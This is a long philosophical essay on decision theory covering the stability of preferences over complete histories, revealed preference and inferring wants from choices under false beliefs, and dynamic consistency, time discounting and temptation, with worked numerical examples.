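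The missing entry in the table is a separate problem. To find the value of lasting harm given the news, we would have to average over histories in which she suffers lasting harm and the news is true. There aren't any, so the formula divides zero by zero. Bradley and Stefánsson's claim about the order of worlds therefore covers only worlds with a probability above zero. Bradley and List say that we need "suitable provisions" for learning propositions of zero probability, and set the matter aside.

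The formula doesn't determine a value for lasting harm, so if we want one, we have to stipulate it. Any number would lead to the same choices, because the patient would be multiplying it by zero. The obvious choice is to subtract 8.5 from its original value, as with the other two outcomes, which gives −8.5. This fits how people talk about narrow escapes. Years later, the patient will surely say that lasting harm would have been worse than what happened. Someone who starts with u(w) for every history, as in premise 4, has already assumed a value for lasting harm.

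### Being unsure what is good

The argument so far assumes that someone who knows all the facts about a history has nothing left to learn about its value. But people can be unsure what is good as well as what will happen.

Suppose Tom promised his aunt that he would look after her roses, and she has since died. He knows exactly what would happen if he kept the promise or broke it, but he can't decide whether promises to the dead matter. Keeping this one has a value of −2 for the afternoons he would lose, plus 5 if such promises matter. His credence that they matter is 0.6, so keeping the promise is worth 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1, compared with 0 for breaking it. After a week of thinking, with no new facts, his credence falls to 0.3, and keeping the promise is worth 0.3 × 5 − 2 = −0.5. He has reversed his ranking of two histories even though he already knew every ordinary fact about both.

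Lewis responds to this kind of case in the 1988 paper, in a passage that Bradley and Stefánsson quote. He says that a maximally specific case must be specific in every relevant respect, so it includes a hypothesis about what is good. His example is a case in which pain is the only good thing and all of us are about to be in excruciating pain for ever. He says this would be good, since pain is good in that case. He doesn't believe that pain is good, so he gives the case negligible credence, but this doesn't lower its value.

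We can treat Tom the same way. Keeping the promise is worth 3 in a history where promises to the dead matter and −2 in one where they don't, and breaking it is worth 0 in either. Over the week, those values stayed the same and only his belief about which kind of history he is in changed.

But if a history has to settle everything about goodness, it has to settle whether it is good that keeping the promise is good, and so on, with no obvious place to stop. It would eventually have to include an evaluation of itself as a whole. Bradley and Stefánsson think it quite implausible that anyone who believes in propositions about goodness has to accept these self-evaluating ones. They prefer a construction from Bradley and List, in which a possibility is a pair consisting of a complete set of ordinary facts and a complete set of facts about how good those are, with no further facts about how good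 it is that something is good.

Tom's two histories contain only the ordinary facts, so his ranking of them depends partly on his credences about value. Learning an ordinary fact still can't reverse that ranking if he updates in the usual Bayesian way, where his new credence in a claim is his old credence given what he has learned. Any ordinary fact he could learn without ruling out a history is already part of that history, so he has already taken it into account when he asks how likely the promise is to matter given that history. The same is true of news about the labels on a bottle or what became of the roses. Tom reversed his ranking because he changed his beliefs about what matters, which are not beliefs about means.

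Bradley and List think evaluations can be less stable than this. They give the example of how much each event in a decathlon should count towards being a good athlete. If we are good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, we will prefer worlds in which the high jump counts for more. If we find out that we are going to run well, we may instead prefer worlds in which the 100 metres counts for more. They conclude that our evaluations of worlds change with our beliefs about how we will perform.

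But "worlds in which the high jump counts for more" describes many worlds, and we perform well in some and badly in others. If we specify how well we run and jump and how much each event counts, that settles how good we are as athletes, and news about our running can no longer change it. Our reversal seems to be of the same kind as Ines's. She changed her mind about wealth because the news made a bad way of being wealthy more likely, and we change ours because the news makes one way of doing well more likely.

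### What histories add to states

We could get much of this stability without histories. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes an agent who can be in one of three states, A, B or C, and cares only about which state she is in. She likes C best, then A, then B. She is now in A and can reach C only through B, so she should go to B, even though she prefers A to B.

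According to nostalgebraist, an agent who can plan ahead may move from a state she prefers to one she likes less, though people who reason with diagrams of this kind often assume she never will. To avoid this confusion, nostalgebraist uses a distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. A state's reward is how good it is to be in that state, regardless of how the agent might get there or where she can go next. Its planned value also takes into account what she can do from there.

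Suppose Mia has ten nights of holiday. A night in the hotel where she is staying (A) is worth 5, a night on a station bench (B) is worth 1, and a night in a house by the sea (C) is worth 9. The only train to the sea leaves before dawn, so she would have to spend the first night at the station. If she stays in the hotel, the holiday is worth 50. If she spends one night at the station and nine by the sea, it is worth 1 + 9 × 9 = 82, so she leaves the hotel.

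Then she hears that the line to the sea has closed. If she went to the station now, her best option would be to return to the hotel in the morning, and the holiday would be worth 1 + 9 × 5 = 46. So she stays where she is. The planned value of going to the station has dropped from 82 to 46, but the reward for a night there is still 1. If she has a credence of q that the line is open, going to the station is worth 82q + 46(1 − q), and she should go if q is above 1/9.

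A fixed reward for each state also survives a change of belief about means because, like u(w), it is specified separately from beliefs about how to get what one wants. If we decided which of two states Mia prefers only after finding out where she could go from each, every new plan she thought of would count as a change in her preferences. nostalgebraist rejects this reading because it confuses what an agent wants for its own sake with what she wants as a means.

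One advantage of ranking histories is that we can represent preferences about how states are combined. When Mia adds up her rewards, she is already ranking ten-night histories, but by a very restrictive rule. It treats a bad night at the start and a bad night at the end as equally bad, since both holidays total 82, though she may much prefer to get the bad night over with. Giving less weight to later nights would make this worse, because it would favour leaving the bad night until last. Giving them more weight would help in this case, but not if she likes variety and a third night in any one place is worth less to her than the first, because the value of a night then depends on where she has been before.

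nostalgebraist accepts that some preferences are like this, and says that we would have to build them into the states. Instead of "in the house by the sea" we would have "in the house by the sea after a night at the station", with a separate reward. That works, but once a state includes everything about how the agent got there, it is just a history up to that moment.

A ranking of complete histories would also survive news that has nothing to do with means. Suppose the line is open after all, and Mia learns that the owner of the house evicted an elderly tenant last month so that he could let it to visitors. As with Nadia's diary, the event may have left no trace, but Mia may still think much less of staying there and reduce the reward from 9 to 3. Ten nights in the hotel, worth 50, are now better than the trip to the sea, worth 1 + 9 × 3 = 28. Her ranking has changed because of the house's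 past, which a description of the house at one moment leaves open. If she had been ranking complete histories, she would already have ranked those with the eviction separately from those without it, and she would only have had to change her mind about which of them the train would take her to.

A commenter on nostalgebraist's post recommends describing the original puzzle in terms of histories too. The agent can either stay in A indefinitely or spend a little while in B before moving to C. She prefers the second history and picks it. Because she is comparing histories rather than A and B, she can reach C without acting against a preference.

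## Can we tell from choices what someone prefers, if her beliefs may be wrong?

In the examples so far, we knew what people preferred because we made up their preferences. With real people, we usually see only what they choose. Someone who only saw the patient swallow the white pill would be wrong to conclude that she liked its result best.

Many economists have nevertheless hoped to work from choices alone, an approach called revealed preference theory. Beck recounts that Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to rid economics of utility, which most people thought nobody could measure. In 1950 Houthakker showed that suitable restrictions on people's choices have the same implications for consumer demand as the older theory of preferences, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Some supporters of the approach go further and claim that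 a preference is nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices.

Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, gives the example of Eve, who would order lobster whenever it is on the menu, and steak rather than salad when there is no lobster. When we infer from these choices that she likes lobster best, then steak, then salad, we assume that she knows what lobster is and expects the waiter to bring it.

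### Two gardeners

Asta and Bo each have an ailing pear tree, and each prunes it hard. Asta loves her tree and thinks hard pruning will probably save it. Bo would like to be rid of his because it darkens his kitchen. The council won't let him fell it, but he thinks hard pruning will probably kill it.

| | Asta | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if the tree lives | 10 | 0 |
| Utility if the tree dies | 0 | 10 |
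| Credence that it will live if pruned | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Credence that it will live if left alone | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expected utility of pruning | 8 | 8 |
| Expected utility of leaving it alone | 3 | 3 |

Asta and Bo rank the outcomes in opposite orders and have opposite beliefs about what pruning does, so they both prune. They would also go to the same trouble to do it, since each thinks pruning is better by 5. If pruning kills such trees, Asta has brought about the outcome she ranks last and Bo the one he ranks first.

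We can see what has gone wrong by subtracting the expected utility of leaving the tree from that of pruning it. If p is the credence that the tree will live if pruned, and q the credence that it will live if left alone, the difference is

U(prune) − U(leave) = (p − q) × (u(lives) − u(dies)).

For Asta this is 0.5 × 10, and for Bo it is −0.5 × −10. When we see someone prune, we learn at most that the product is positive. The factors could both be positive or both be negative, and they could be any size. We can infer whether she wants the tree to live only if we know whether she thinks pruning helps it, and vice versa.

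More evidence can separate them. We have seen that news about means gives people no grounds to change their ranking of histories, so we can give Asta and Bo the same news and watch what they do. Suppose a tree surgeon convinces both that a pruned tree has a 0.05 chance of living and an unpruned one a 0.6 chance. Pruning is now worth 0.5 to Asta and leaving the tree is worth 6, so she puts the saw away. For Bo the figures are 9.5 and 4, so he keeps pruning. This test relies on Invariance, because if the news had also changed what Asta wanted for her tree, her new choice would be poor evidence of what she wanted before.

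We could also wait until the trees die and see who is upset. Beck makes a similar point with an example from Francesco Guala. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give anything and is sorry that there will be no fair, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is evidence that he would contribute if he expected others to, and we can observe it before he ever contributes.

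### Could a preference still be a pattern of choice?

Hausman argued in 2000 that economists should stop talking about revealed preference because choices depend on belief as well as preference. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates the argument with an investor who buys one stock rather than another. To explain the purchase, we need to know that she wants larger returns and that she expects this stock to bring them. Hausman grants that if we take someone's beliefs as given, we can infer her preferences from her choices without much difficulty, but he thinks this gives us no reason to define preferences as choices.

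One reply is to describe the options as the agent sees them. Sam, who ate the wasabi, chose what he took to be avocado, and Asta chose "pruning that will probably save the tree". Beck discusses Johanna Thoma's version of this reply, which requires a description of someone's options to be consistent with her beliefs about them. The description must also include any feature if her choice would depend on whether she believed it was present. Thoma accepts that economists then need to know something about people's beliefs, but claims that they can still ignore people's motives.

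Suppose Asta also believes that the branches will make good kindling. Under Thoma's rule, we mention the kindling only if it would affect her choice. Beck objects that the obvious reason a feature affects someone's choice is that she cares about it, so the rule still depends on her motives. Thoma could answer that we can find out which features matter by varying them, without a theory of why they matter. But we would have to vary what Asta believes about the kindling, and we can't do that just by watching her.

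Clarke defends a different version, in which statements about preference in economic models are shorthand for statements about choice. By his definition, Eve weakly prefers x to y, in a technical sense, if there is some circumstance in which she would choose a guarantee of x when a guarantee of y was also on offer. This does distinguish the gardeners, since Asta would choose a guarantee that her tree will live, and Bo a guarantee that his will die. But they would do so only if they believed the guarantees, and Clarke sets aside Hausman's argument about belief. He also counts only circumstances in which Eve's ordinary preferences are the same as they actually are, so, as he acknowledges, his definition does not reduce preferences to choices. He aims only to protect economic theory from misguided psychological criticism.

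Thoma also has a positive argument for identifying preferences with choices. A woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her a single consistent ranking, a theorist must distinguish coffee before a meeting from coffee on a quiet day. According to Thoma, our everyday desires are much less detailed than this, and there is little evidence that people form such detailed attitudes before they choose. Beck answers that a preference can be whatever state of the person produces the whole pattern of choices, even if she is unaware of much of it. If we had watched her only on quiet days, "she always prefers coffee" would fit everything we had seen but would be false as a claim about what makes her choose. A defender of revealed preference who includes hypothetical choices can also call it false, but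 he would then need grounds for saying what she would do before a meeting. What we know of her desires is an obvious source of such grounds. Thoma later remarks, in *Reply to Hausman* (2023), that Hausman concedes in his answer to her that the constraints of decision theory are idealizations.

Economists also use preferences to explain choices, which looks impossible if preferences are just choices. Kate Vredenburgh has suggested that one choice might explain another, using the theory that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. For example, a woman who chooses coffee over tea will usually also choose a coin flip for coffee over a coin flip for tea, perhaps because of the first choice. Beck argues that if we pushed her hand towards the tea and changed nothing else about her, she would presumably still choose the coin flip for coffee. To change both choices,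 we would have to change something that underlies them, and Beck thinks that is what economists mean by a preference.

### Slips and perverse choosers

Berneman thinks Hausman concedes too much when he says that choices reveal preferences once we know the agent's beliefs. Suppose the investor wants larger returns and believes that a soybean fund will bring them at no greater risk than a mutual fund. She ends up with the mutual fund because she makes a mistake with the order or some emotion interferes. If we know her beliefs and see what she buys, we will wrongly infer that she prefers smaller returns. Berneman concludes that a choice also depends on whether the agent's belief and preference were "efficacious", meaning that they produced it.

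Berneman argues that if we treat the purchase as showing what she really believed, we can never know her beliefs before she chooses, so we can't take them as given to work out her preferences.

An observer can discount most simple slips by looking at many choices, or at choices with more at stake. In an experiment reported in *Off-Path Beliefs* (Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler, 2026), people made one-off choices between two sums of money for themselves, and took the smaller sum 2.37 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the difference was larger. Neither approach works for an emotion that interferes every time.

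In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine an extreme case. A man has a clear idea of what would make him happy, but because of a fault in how he makes decisions, he always picks whatever will make him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, so none of them will look like a mistake, however many we observe, and we can represent him as maximizing the exact opposite of what he wants.

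Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind for AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce the behaviour we see. Choosing the simplest pair does not help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any. One such pair combines the reverse of the true reward function with a planner that always does as badly as possible by it. They conclude that we need assumptions we cannot get from observing behaviour. This result still stands, and researchers have responded by looking for suitable assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward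 Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues had programs learn the biases of simulated people as well as their goals, with mixed results. The programs either knew the goals in some tasks or assumed that the people were close to rational.

### Bets on a coin

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) points out that economists already rely on such assumptions. Suppose a woman always chooses cake over a painful death. Her choices are consistent with her being happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her without giving her a choice. Dying after choosing to and dying without a choice belong to different histories, and offering her options always rules out the second kind. Everyone dismisses this possibility because of what we assume about people, not because of anything she chose.

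Köszegi and Rabin propose making equally modest assumptions about mistakes, starting with bets. Suppose a woman can bet on the next flip of a fair coin. A correct bet on tails gives her a 0.45 chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on heads gives her a 0.55 chance. If p is her credence in tails, betting on tails gives her a better chance of the dollar, by her own estimate, only if 0.45p > 0.55(1 − p), which means p > 0.55.

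To find p exactly, we ask her to name a number q between 0 and 1, and then draw a number r from the same range at random. If r is below q, she gets a bet on tails that wins the dollar with probability 1 − r if tails comes up. Otherwise she gets a bet on heads that wins it with probability r if heads comes up. By her own estimate, her chance of winning is p(1 − r) with the first bet and (1 − p)r with the second. The first is greater whenever r is below p, so she does best to name her real credence.

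Suppose she names 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails in a row. Each flip is independent of the others, so the last two figures are wrong. It is much more plausible that she believes the gambler's fallacy, and thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads, than that she knows the odds and just enjoys betting on a change.

After six heads, we offer her two arrangements. Under the first, she gets blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Under the second, it is the other way round. She chooses the first. If b and h are her utilities for blueberries and huckleberries, then

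0.55b + 0.45h > 0.45b + 0.55h,

so 0.1b > 0.1h, and she likes blueberries more. After six tails she switches to the second arrangement, as she should if she likes blueberries more and now thinks heads is due. Before any flips, she is indifferent.

We can tell which berries she prefers because she is wrong about the coin and we know how she is wrong. If she had correctly believed that the chances were equal, both arrangements would have been worth the same to her, and we could not have learned her preference from her choice. If she had thought that runs tend to continue, the same choice after six heads would have shown that she prefers huckleberries. If we had explained her bets by a taste for betting on changes, we could have explained her choice of berries the same way, and we would not have learned which she prefers.

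We could ask Asta to bet on whether a pruned tree will live. We could infer the sign of the first factor in the gardeners' formula from her bets, and then the sign of the second from her choice. But this works only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the tree lives, which isn't true if she would spend her winnings on a replacement.

### What Savage's theorem identifies

Savage's theorem seems to show that someone's choices would reveal both what she believes and what she wants, if we could observe enough of them. If her preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, one utility function such that she always prefers the act with the greater expected utility.

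The theorem does not contradict the case of the gardeners, because Savage starts with far more than one choice. He supposes that she has preferences among all possible acts, including every bet, and that we know which consequence each act would have in each state. As with the coin, if she would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow, she thinks rain more likely, provided the prize is equally valuable to her in either. Savage assumes that the utility of a consequence does not depend on the state. Without that assumption, her choices do not determine her probabilities.

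Köszegi and Rabin mention an investor with money in the stock market, who will be poorer if it crashes and will then presumably have more use for an extra dollar. Suppose her credence in a crash is 1/2, and an extra dollar is worth 2 to her after a crash and 1 otherwise. A bet that pays x dollars if there is a crash and y dollars if there isn't is worth 1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × y, or x + y/2, to her. A second investor has a credence of 2/3 in a crash and values an extra dollar at 1 either way. To her, the same bet is worth 2x/3 + y/3, which is 2/3 × (x + y/2). The two investors will therefore rank all such bets in the same order, although the second thinks a crash more likely.

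In general, choices depend on the product of a state's probability and the utility of what happens in it. We can double a state's probability weight and halve the utilities in that state without changing any choice, as long as we rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1 and rescale the utilities to match.

A complete history specifies whether the market crashed, so nobody can receive the same complete history as a prize both in a crash and without one. To use Savage's method, we need a coarser prize, such as a dollar, and must assume that it is worth the same to the investor in every state. That is plausible if the state is the result of a coin flip, but not if it is whether she has lost her life savings. If we suspect that a dollar means more to her after a crash, we need evidence of her expectations other than her bets, such as what she has read and what she says.

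### Is there a preference behind the mistake?

Köszegi and Rabin assume that the woman betting on the coin has a definite preference about berries. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a wider programme that Hausman calls preference purification, in which economists try to work out what people would have preferred if they had reasoned without error. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked if they would sell it. Other students, asked whether they would rather have a mug or money, valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

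Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who insist Joe must have a true preference are picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and have given no psychological account of how that agent reasons.

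Infante and colleagues find the same difficulty in a well-known episode. Savage considered a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He preferred the certain money. He then considered a choice between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, and preferred the chance of the larger prize. These preferences violate expected utility theory. In the first pair, both options include an 89 per cent chance of $500,000, and in the second, both include an 89 per cent chance of nothing. The rest is the same in both pairs, so under the theory he should choose the smaller prize both times or the larger prize both times. Savage asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for 10-to-1 odds in favour of winning $2,500,000, found that he would not, and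 reversed his second preference. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but no reason to think that he had found the only correct answer.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions three claims by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose rather than try to satisfy such preferences. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that his response still relies on an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) notes that there is no explicit consensus on what purified preferences are supposed to be.

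The criticism has less force when someone is wrong about a fact. Infante and colleagues accept that people who want to pay less for electricity but pick an expensive tariff because the pricing is complicated have made a mistake by their own standards. The patient with the white pill is in a similar position. From her ranking of the results alone, we can say what she would have chosen if she had known what the pills did, without imagining her as a perfect reasoner. The woman betting on the coin is also wrong about a fact, and if asked, she would probably say that tails was due. By contrast, Savage knew all the probabilities and the students knew what a mug was, so they had no false belief to correct.

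Sometimes it is clear that someone has made a mistake but not which of her preferences we should go by. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may still want to avoid anaesthetic but be unable to go through with it, in which case her earlier preference is the better guide. Both explanations fit her wrong prediction, and Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that would tell them apart.

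## Does a fixed ranking of histories make an agent stick to her plans?

The woman who planned to give birth without anaesthetic, and then asked for it, did not stick to her plan. Decision theorists call someone dynamically consistent if, at each point she reaches, she carries out the plan she judged best at the start. An agent with a fixed ranking of histories is guaranteed to be dynamically consistent only under some further conditions, even though she is always after the same thing.

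### The simple case

Leyla can spend Saturday hiking or in a museum, and she will hear the weather forecast on Friday. Hiking has a utility of 10 for her in sunshine and 0 in rain, and the museum has a utility of 6 in any weather. Her credence that the forecast will be good is 0.6. Her credence in sunshine is 0.9 given a good forecast and 0.2 given a bad one, so hiking will have an expected utility of 9 after a good forecast and 2 after a bad one.

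| Plan | Worth after a good forecast | Worth after a bad forecast | Expected utility on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike whatever the forecast | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Museum whatever the forecast | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hike if good, museum if bad | 9 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Museum if good, hike if bad | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |

On Thursday, she judges it best to hike after a good forecast and go to the museum after a bad one. The forecast is bad. Hiking is now worth 2 and the museum 6, so she goes to the museum. If she had had to choose on Thursday without waiting for the forecast, she would have gone hiking, which was then worth 6.2. The forecast reversed that derived preference, but she still followed her plan, which already covered a bad forecast.

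To prove this in general, suppose an agent will learn exactly one of E₁, E₂ and so on before she chooses. Let aᵢ be the act her plan prescribes if she learns Eᵢ, and let U(a | E) = Σ P(w | a and E) × u(w) be the expected utility of act a given E.

1. The plan's expected utility is Σ P(Eᵢ) × U(aᵢ | Eᵢ), summing over the things she might learn.
2. If she changes what she would do after Eᵢ, she changes only the term for Eᵢ. So in the best plan, each aᵢ has the greatest U(a | Eᵢ) of all the acts open to her then. Otherwise she could improve the total by putting a better act in its place. (This ignores any Eᵢ with a probability of zero.)
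3. When she learns Eᵢ, she conditionalises, or in other words updates in the usual Bayesian way. So her new P(w | a) is her old P(w | a and Eᵢ).
4. Since u has not changed, the expected utility she now gives to each act a is U(a | Eᵢ).
5. So by her present judgement, no act is better than the one her plan prescribed (from 2 and 4).

Another act may be equally good, in which case she has no reason to depart from the plan but loses nothing if she does. If she has a series of choices ahead, we can let a stand for everything she would do from a given choice onward, and repeat the argument at each choice.

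### Dropping the conditions

If Leyla does not conditionalise, step 3 fails. Suppose she hears the bad forecast but decides that the forecasters are due for a mistake because they have been right so often lately. Her credence in sunshine rises to 0.7, which makes hiking worth 7, so she goes hiking even though she wants exactly what she wanted on Thursday.

Step 4 fails if u changes. If Leyla comes to care so little for museums that a visit has a utility of only 1, she will go hiking after a bad forecast even though she believes it.

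Step 2 works only if the agent values a plan by adding up separate terms, as expected utility theory requires. Savage's preferences about large prizes, before he corrected them, didn't fit this. A woman with the same preferences might face an 89 per cent chance of getting nothing and an 11 per cent chance of being able to choose between $500,000 and a gamble with 10 chances in 11 of winning $2,500,000. She plans to gamble, because she prefers a 10 per cent chance of the larger prize to an 11 per cent chance of the smaller one. But if she gets to choose, she takes the $500,000, because she prefers having it for certain to taking the gamble. She abandons her plan even though her ranking of the possible sums hasn't changed.

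Finally, step 1 uses the same P(Eᵢ) for every plan, which is wrong if Mary's plan affects what she is likely to learn. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, she will find two transparent boxes. The small one always contains $1. A predictor, who is right nine times in ten, puts $10 in the large one only if he expects her to leave the small one behind when she sees that the large one is full. If she plans to leave it behind, her expected winnings are 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 dollars, since she can still take the dollar if the large box is empty. If she plans always to take both, her expected winnings are 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 dollars. So before the prediction she judges it best to plan to leave the small box. But once she sees that the large box is full, she can get $11 by taking both or $10 by keeping to her plan. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that someone who could bind herself before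 the prediction to taking only the large box, leaving her later self no choice, should do so.

The proof also assumes that what happens after the news she gets does not depend on what she would have done after other news. Predictors can violate this assumption too.

### Rewards that lose value with delay

Economists have paid particular attention to one way in which u can change. Rosa discounts delayed rewards, so a reward that would be worth x to her immediately is worth x/(1 + d) if it is d days away. She can have a reward of 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 11.

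| When Rosa compares them | 100 on day 10 | 150 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Day 9 | 50 | 50 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 75 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the larger reward, but on day 10 she takes the smaller one, though she has learned nothing new about either. She has reversed her ranking of two histories, one with 100 on day 10 and one with 150 on day 11.

Now suppose Rosa attaches the same weights to dates on the calendar. A reward on day 10 counts for 1/11 of its immediate value, and a reward on day 11 for 1/12, whatever day it is when she thinks about them. On day 10 she still compares 9.1 with 12.5, so she waits. Her weights now depend only on the histories, so her ranking stays fixed. This ranking is strange because it makes day 0 matter more than any later day for no apparent reason, but caring about dates is often ordinary. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal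 Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* mentions the economist Robert Strotz's example of someone who wants champagne on her birthday and cares much less for it if it comes late.

Rosa could also discount by delay and stay consistent, if she used a constant rate. If she multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, the two rewards are worth 34.9 and 47.1 to her on day 0, and 100 and 135 on day 10. Both values have grown in the same proportion, so her preferences are unchanged. In 1955 Strotz proved that if the discount depends on delay alone, only a constant rate (which can be zero) keeps an agent consistent. This is known as exponential discounting. Economists came to treat it as the rational standard, although neither of its inventors, Paul Samuelson and Frank Ramsey, had recommended it. Ramsey thought that discounting future utility at all was ethically indefensible.

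If Rosa discounts by x/(1 + d) and foresees on day 0 what she will do, she would give up to 3.4 units of immediate value to make herself wait. Laibson (1997) cites Strotz's remark that people are often willing to pay for such commitments. Leyla would never pay to have her hiking boots locked away, because she expects to choose on Friday by the same standard she holds on Thursday.

Concern for one's future can lead to the same trouble as Rosa's apparent short-sightedness. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a properly forward-looking person cares about his overall well-being in every future period, not only his enjoyment in it, and that this necessarily makes him inconsistent over time. Suppose there are only three days, Monday to Wednesday, and a man's well-being on each day is that day's enjoyment, plus half of his well-being on the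 next day and a quarter of his well-being on the day after that. His well-being on Tuesday is then Tuesday's enjoyment plus half of Wednesday's. On Monday, he counts Wednesday once directly and once through Tuesday, so its enjoyment has a weight of 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, the same as Tuesday's. He therefore plans to give up 10 units of enjoyment on Tuesday for 15 on Wednesday. But on Tuesday he backs out, because those 15 units are then worth only 7.5 to him.

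### Which kind of consistency matters?

A preference like Rosa's on day 0 doesn't prove that she will change her mind, though people often think it does. To see why, we need to separate three conditions on someone choosing between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one.

- **Stationarity:** her preference stays the same if we move both rewards by the same number of days, while she judges on the same day as before.
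- **Time invariance:** her preference stays the same if we move both rewards and the day on which she judges. (This is not the condition called Invariance, which is about changes of credence.)
- **Consistency:** her preference stays the same if we leave the rewards where they are and move only the day on which she judges.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and consistency imply the third. For example, suppose that on day 0 someone prefers a larger reward on day 11 to a smaller one on day 10. If she is stationary, then on day 0 she also prefers the larger reward on day 1 to the smaller one immediately. If she is also time invariant, she will have that same preference about waiting one day when day 10 comes. She will then still prefer to wait until day 11, so she is consistent.

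| How she discounts | Stationary | Time invariant | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + d), by delay | No | Yes | No |
| The same weights, by calendar date | No | No | Yes |
| 0.9 for each day of delay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 for each day when judging on day 0, but 0.5 when judging on day 10 | Yes | No | No |

Whether she will stick to her plan depends only on consistency, but the usual experiment tests stationarity. Researchers ask people to choose between $100 now and $120 in a week, and also between $100 in a year and $120 in a year and a week. Many would take the $100 in the first choice but wait the extra week for $120 in the second. As *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out, they give both answers on the same day, so nobody has reversed a preference. Someone who still wants to wait when the year is up has been consistent.

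In *Time Consistency* (2015), Halevy tested these conditions separately in a series of experiments. At least half of the subjects were consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. A special weakness for immediate rewards, like Rosa's, violates stationarity, so it can explain at most about half of the inconsistency he found. Some of the inconsistency may also have come from news rather than from a change in anyone's ranking of histories. For example, a subject might have learned between sessions that her rent was going up.

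There seems to be no reason to satisfy stationarity for its own sake. Suppose you would rather have fish, vegetables and fish on three successive evenings than vegetables, fish and vegetables. If we add a fish dinner to the start of both menus, you may prefer the second, because the first now has fish twice in a row. This reversal violates a version of stationarity, but someone who ranks whole histories can care about such patterns without changing her mind on any of the four evenings.

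### A second episode

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), Thoma describes a woman who wants to watch one episode of a TV series during her coffee break. Before the break, she likes watching one episode best, then none, and ranks two last because that would leave her work unfinished. After the first episode, she likes two best, then one, then none. Later she returns to her original ranking and wishes she had stopped at one.

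If she foresees all this and always acts on her current preferences, she will not watch anything, because she knows she can't stop at one and at the start she prefers none to two. Yet at every moment she prefers one episode to none. She seems to do badly by her own standards, which suggests that it would be rational for her to resist the second episode. But to resist it, she would have to act against her preference at that time.

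David Gauthier tries to justify resisting temptation by evaluating whole ways of deliberating, not single acts. The tempted viewer should ask what would have happened if she had never resolved to stop at one episode. She would have watched nothing, which even now she thinks is worse than watching one, so she should keep her resolution. Thoma objects that the tempted viewer has no reason to think this way of deliberating is the best one. By her preferences at that moment, it would have been better to deliberate in a way that let her resolve to watch two. Gauthier also points out that she may still want to watch only one episode on future days, but then the policy she likes best is to stop at one every day except today.

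Edward McClennen's defence treats the viewer at different times as partners who all gain by cooperating, since each prefers one episode to none. Thoma asks how separate these partners are. If they are like different people, the later one never agreed to the deal. If they are one person, she has changed her mind and has no reason to keep to the plan, just as a farmer who has promised to help with his neighbour's harvest has no reason to insist on helping if the neighbour would now rather do it alone.

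Both defences assume that her actions should be judged by what she prefers at the time. Thoma thinks we should judge them by her more basic desires, which her preferences may misrepresent. The viewer may care as much as ever about finishing her work but, in the excitement of the story, misjudge what matters more to her. In that case her fundamental ranking has not changed, and she has a straightforward reason to stop at one. If her basic desires have shifted, she no longer has that reason.

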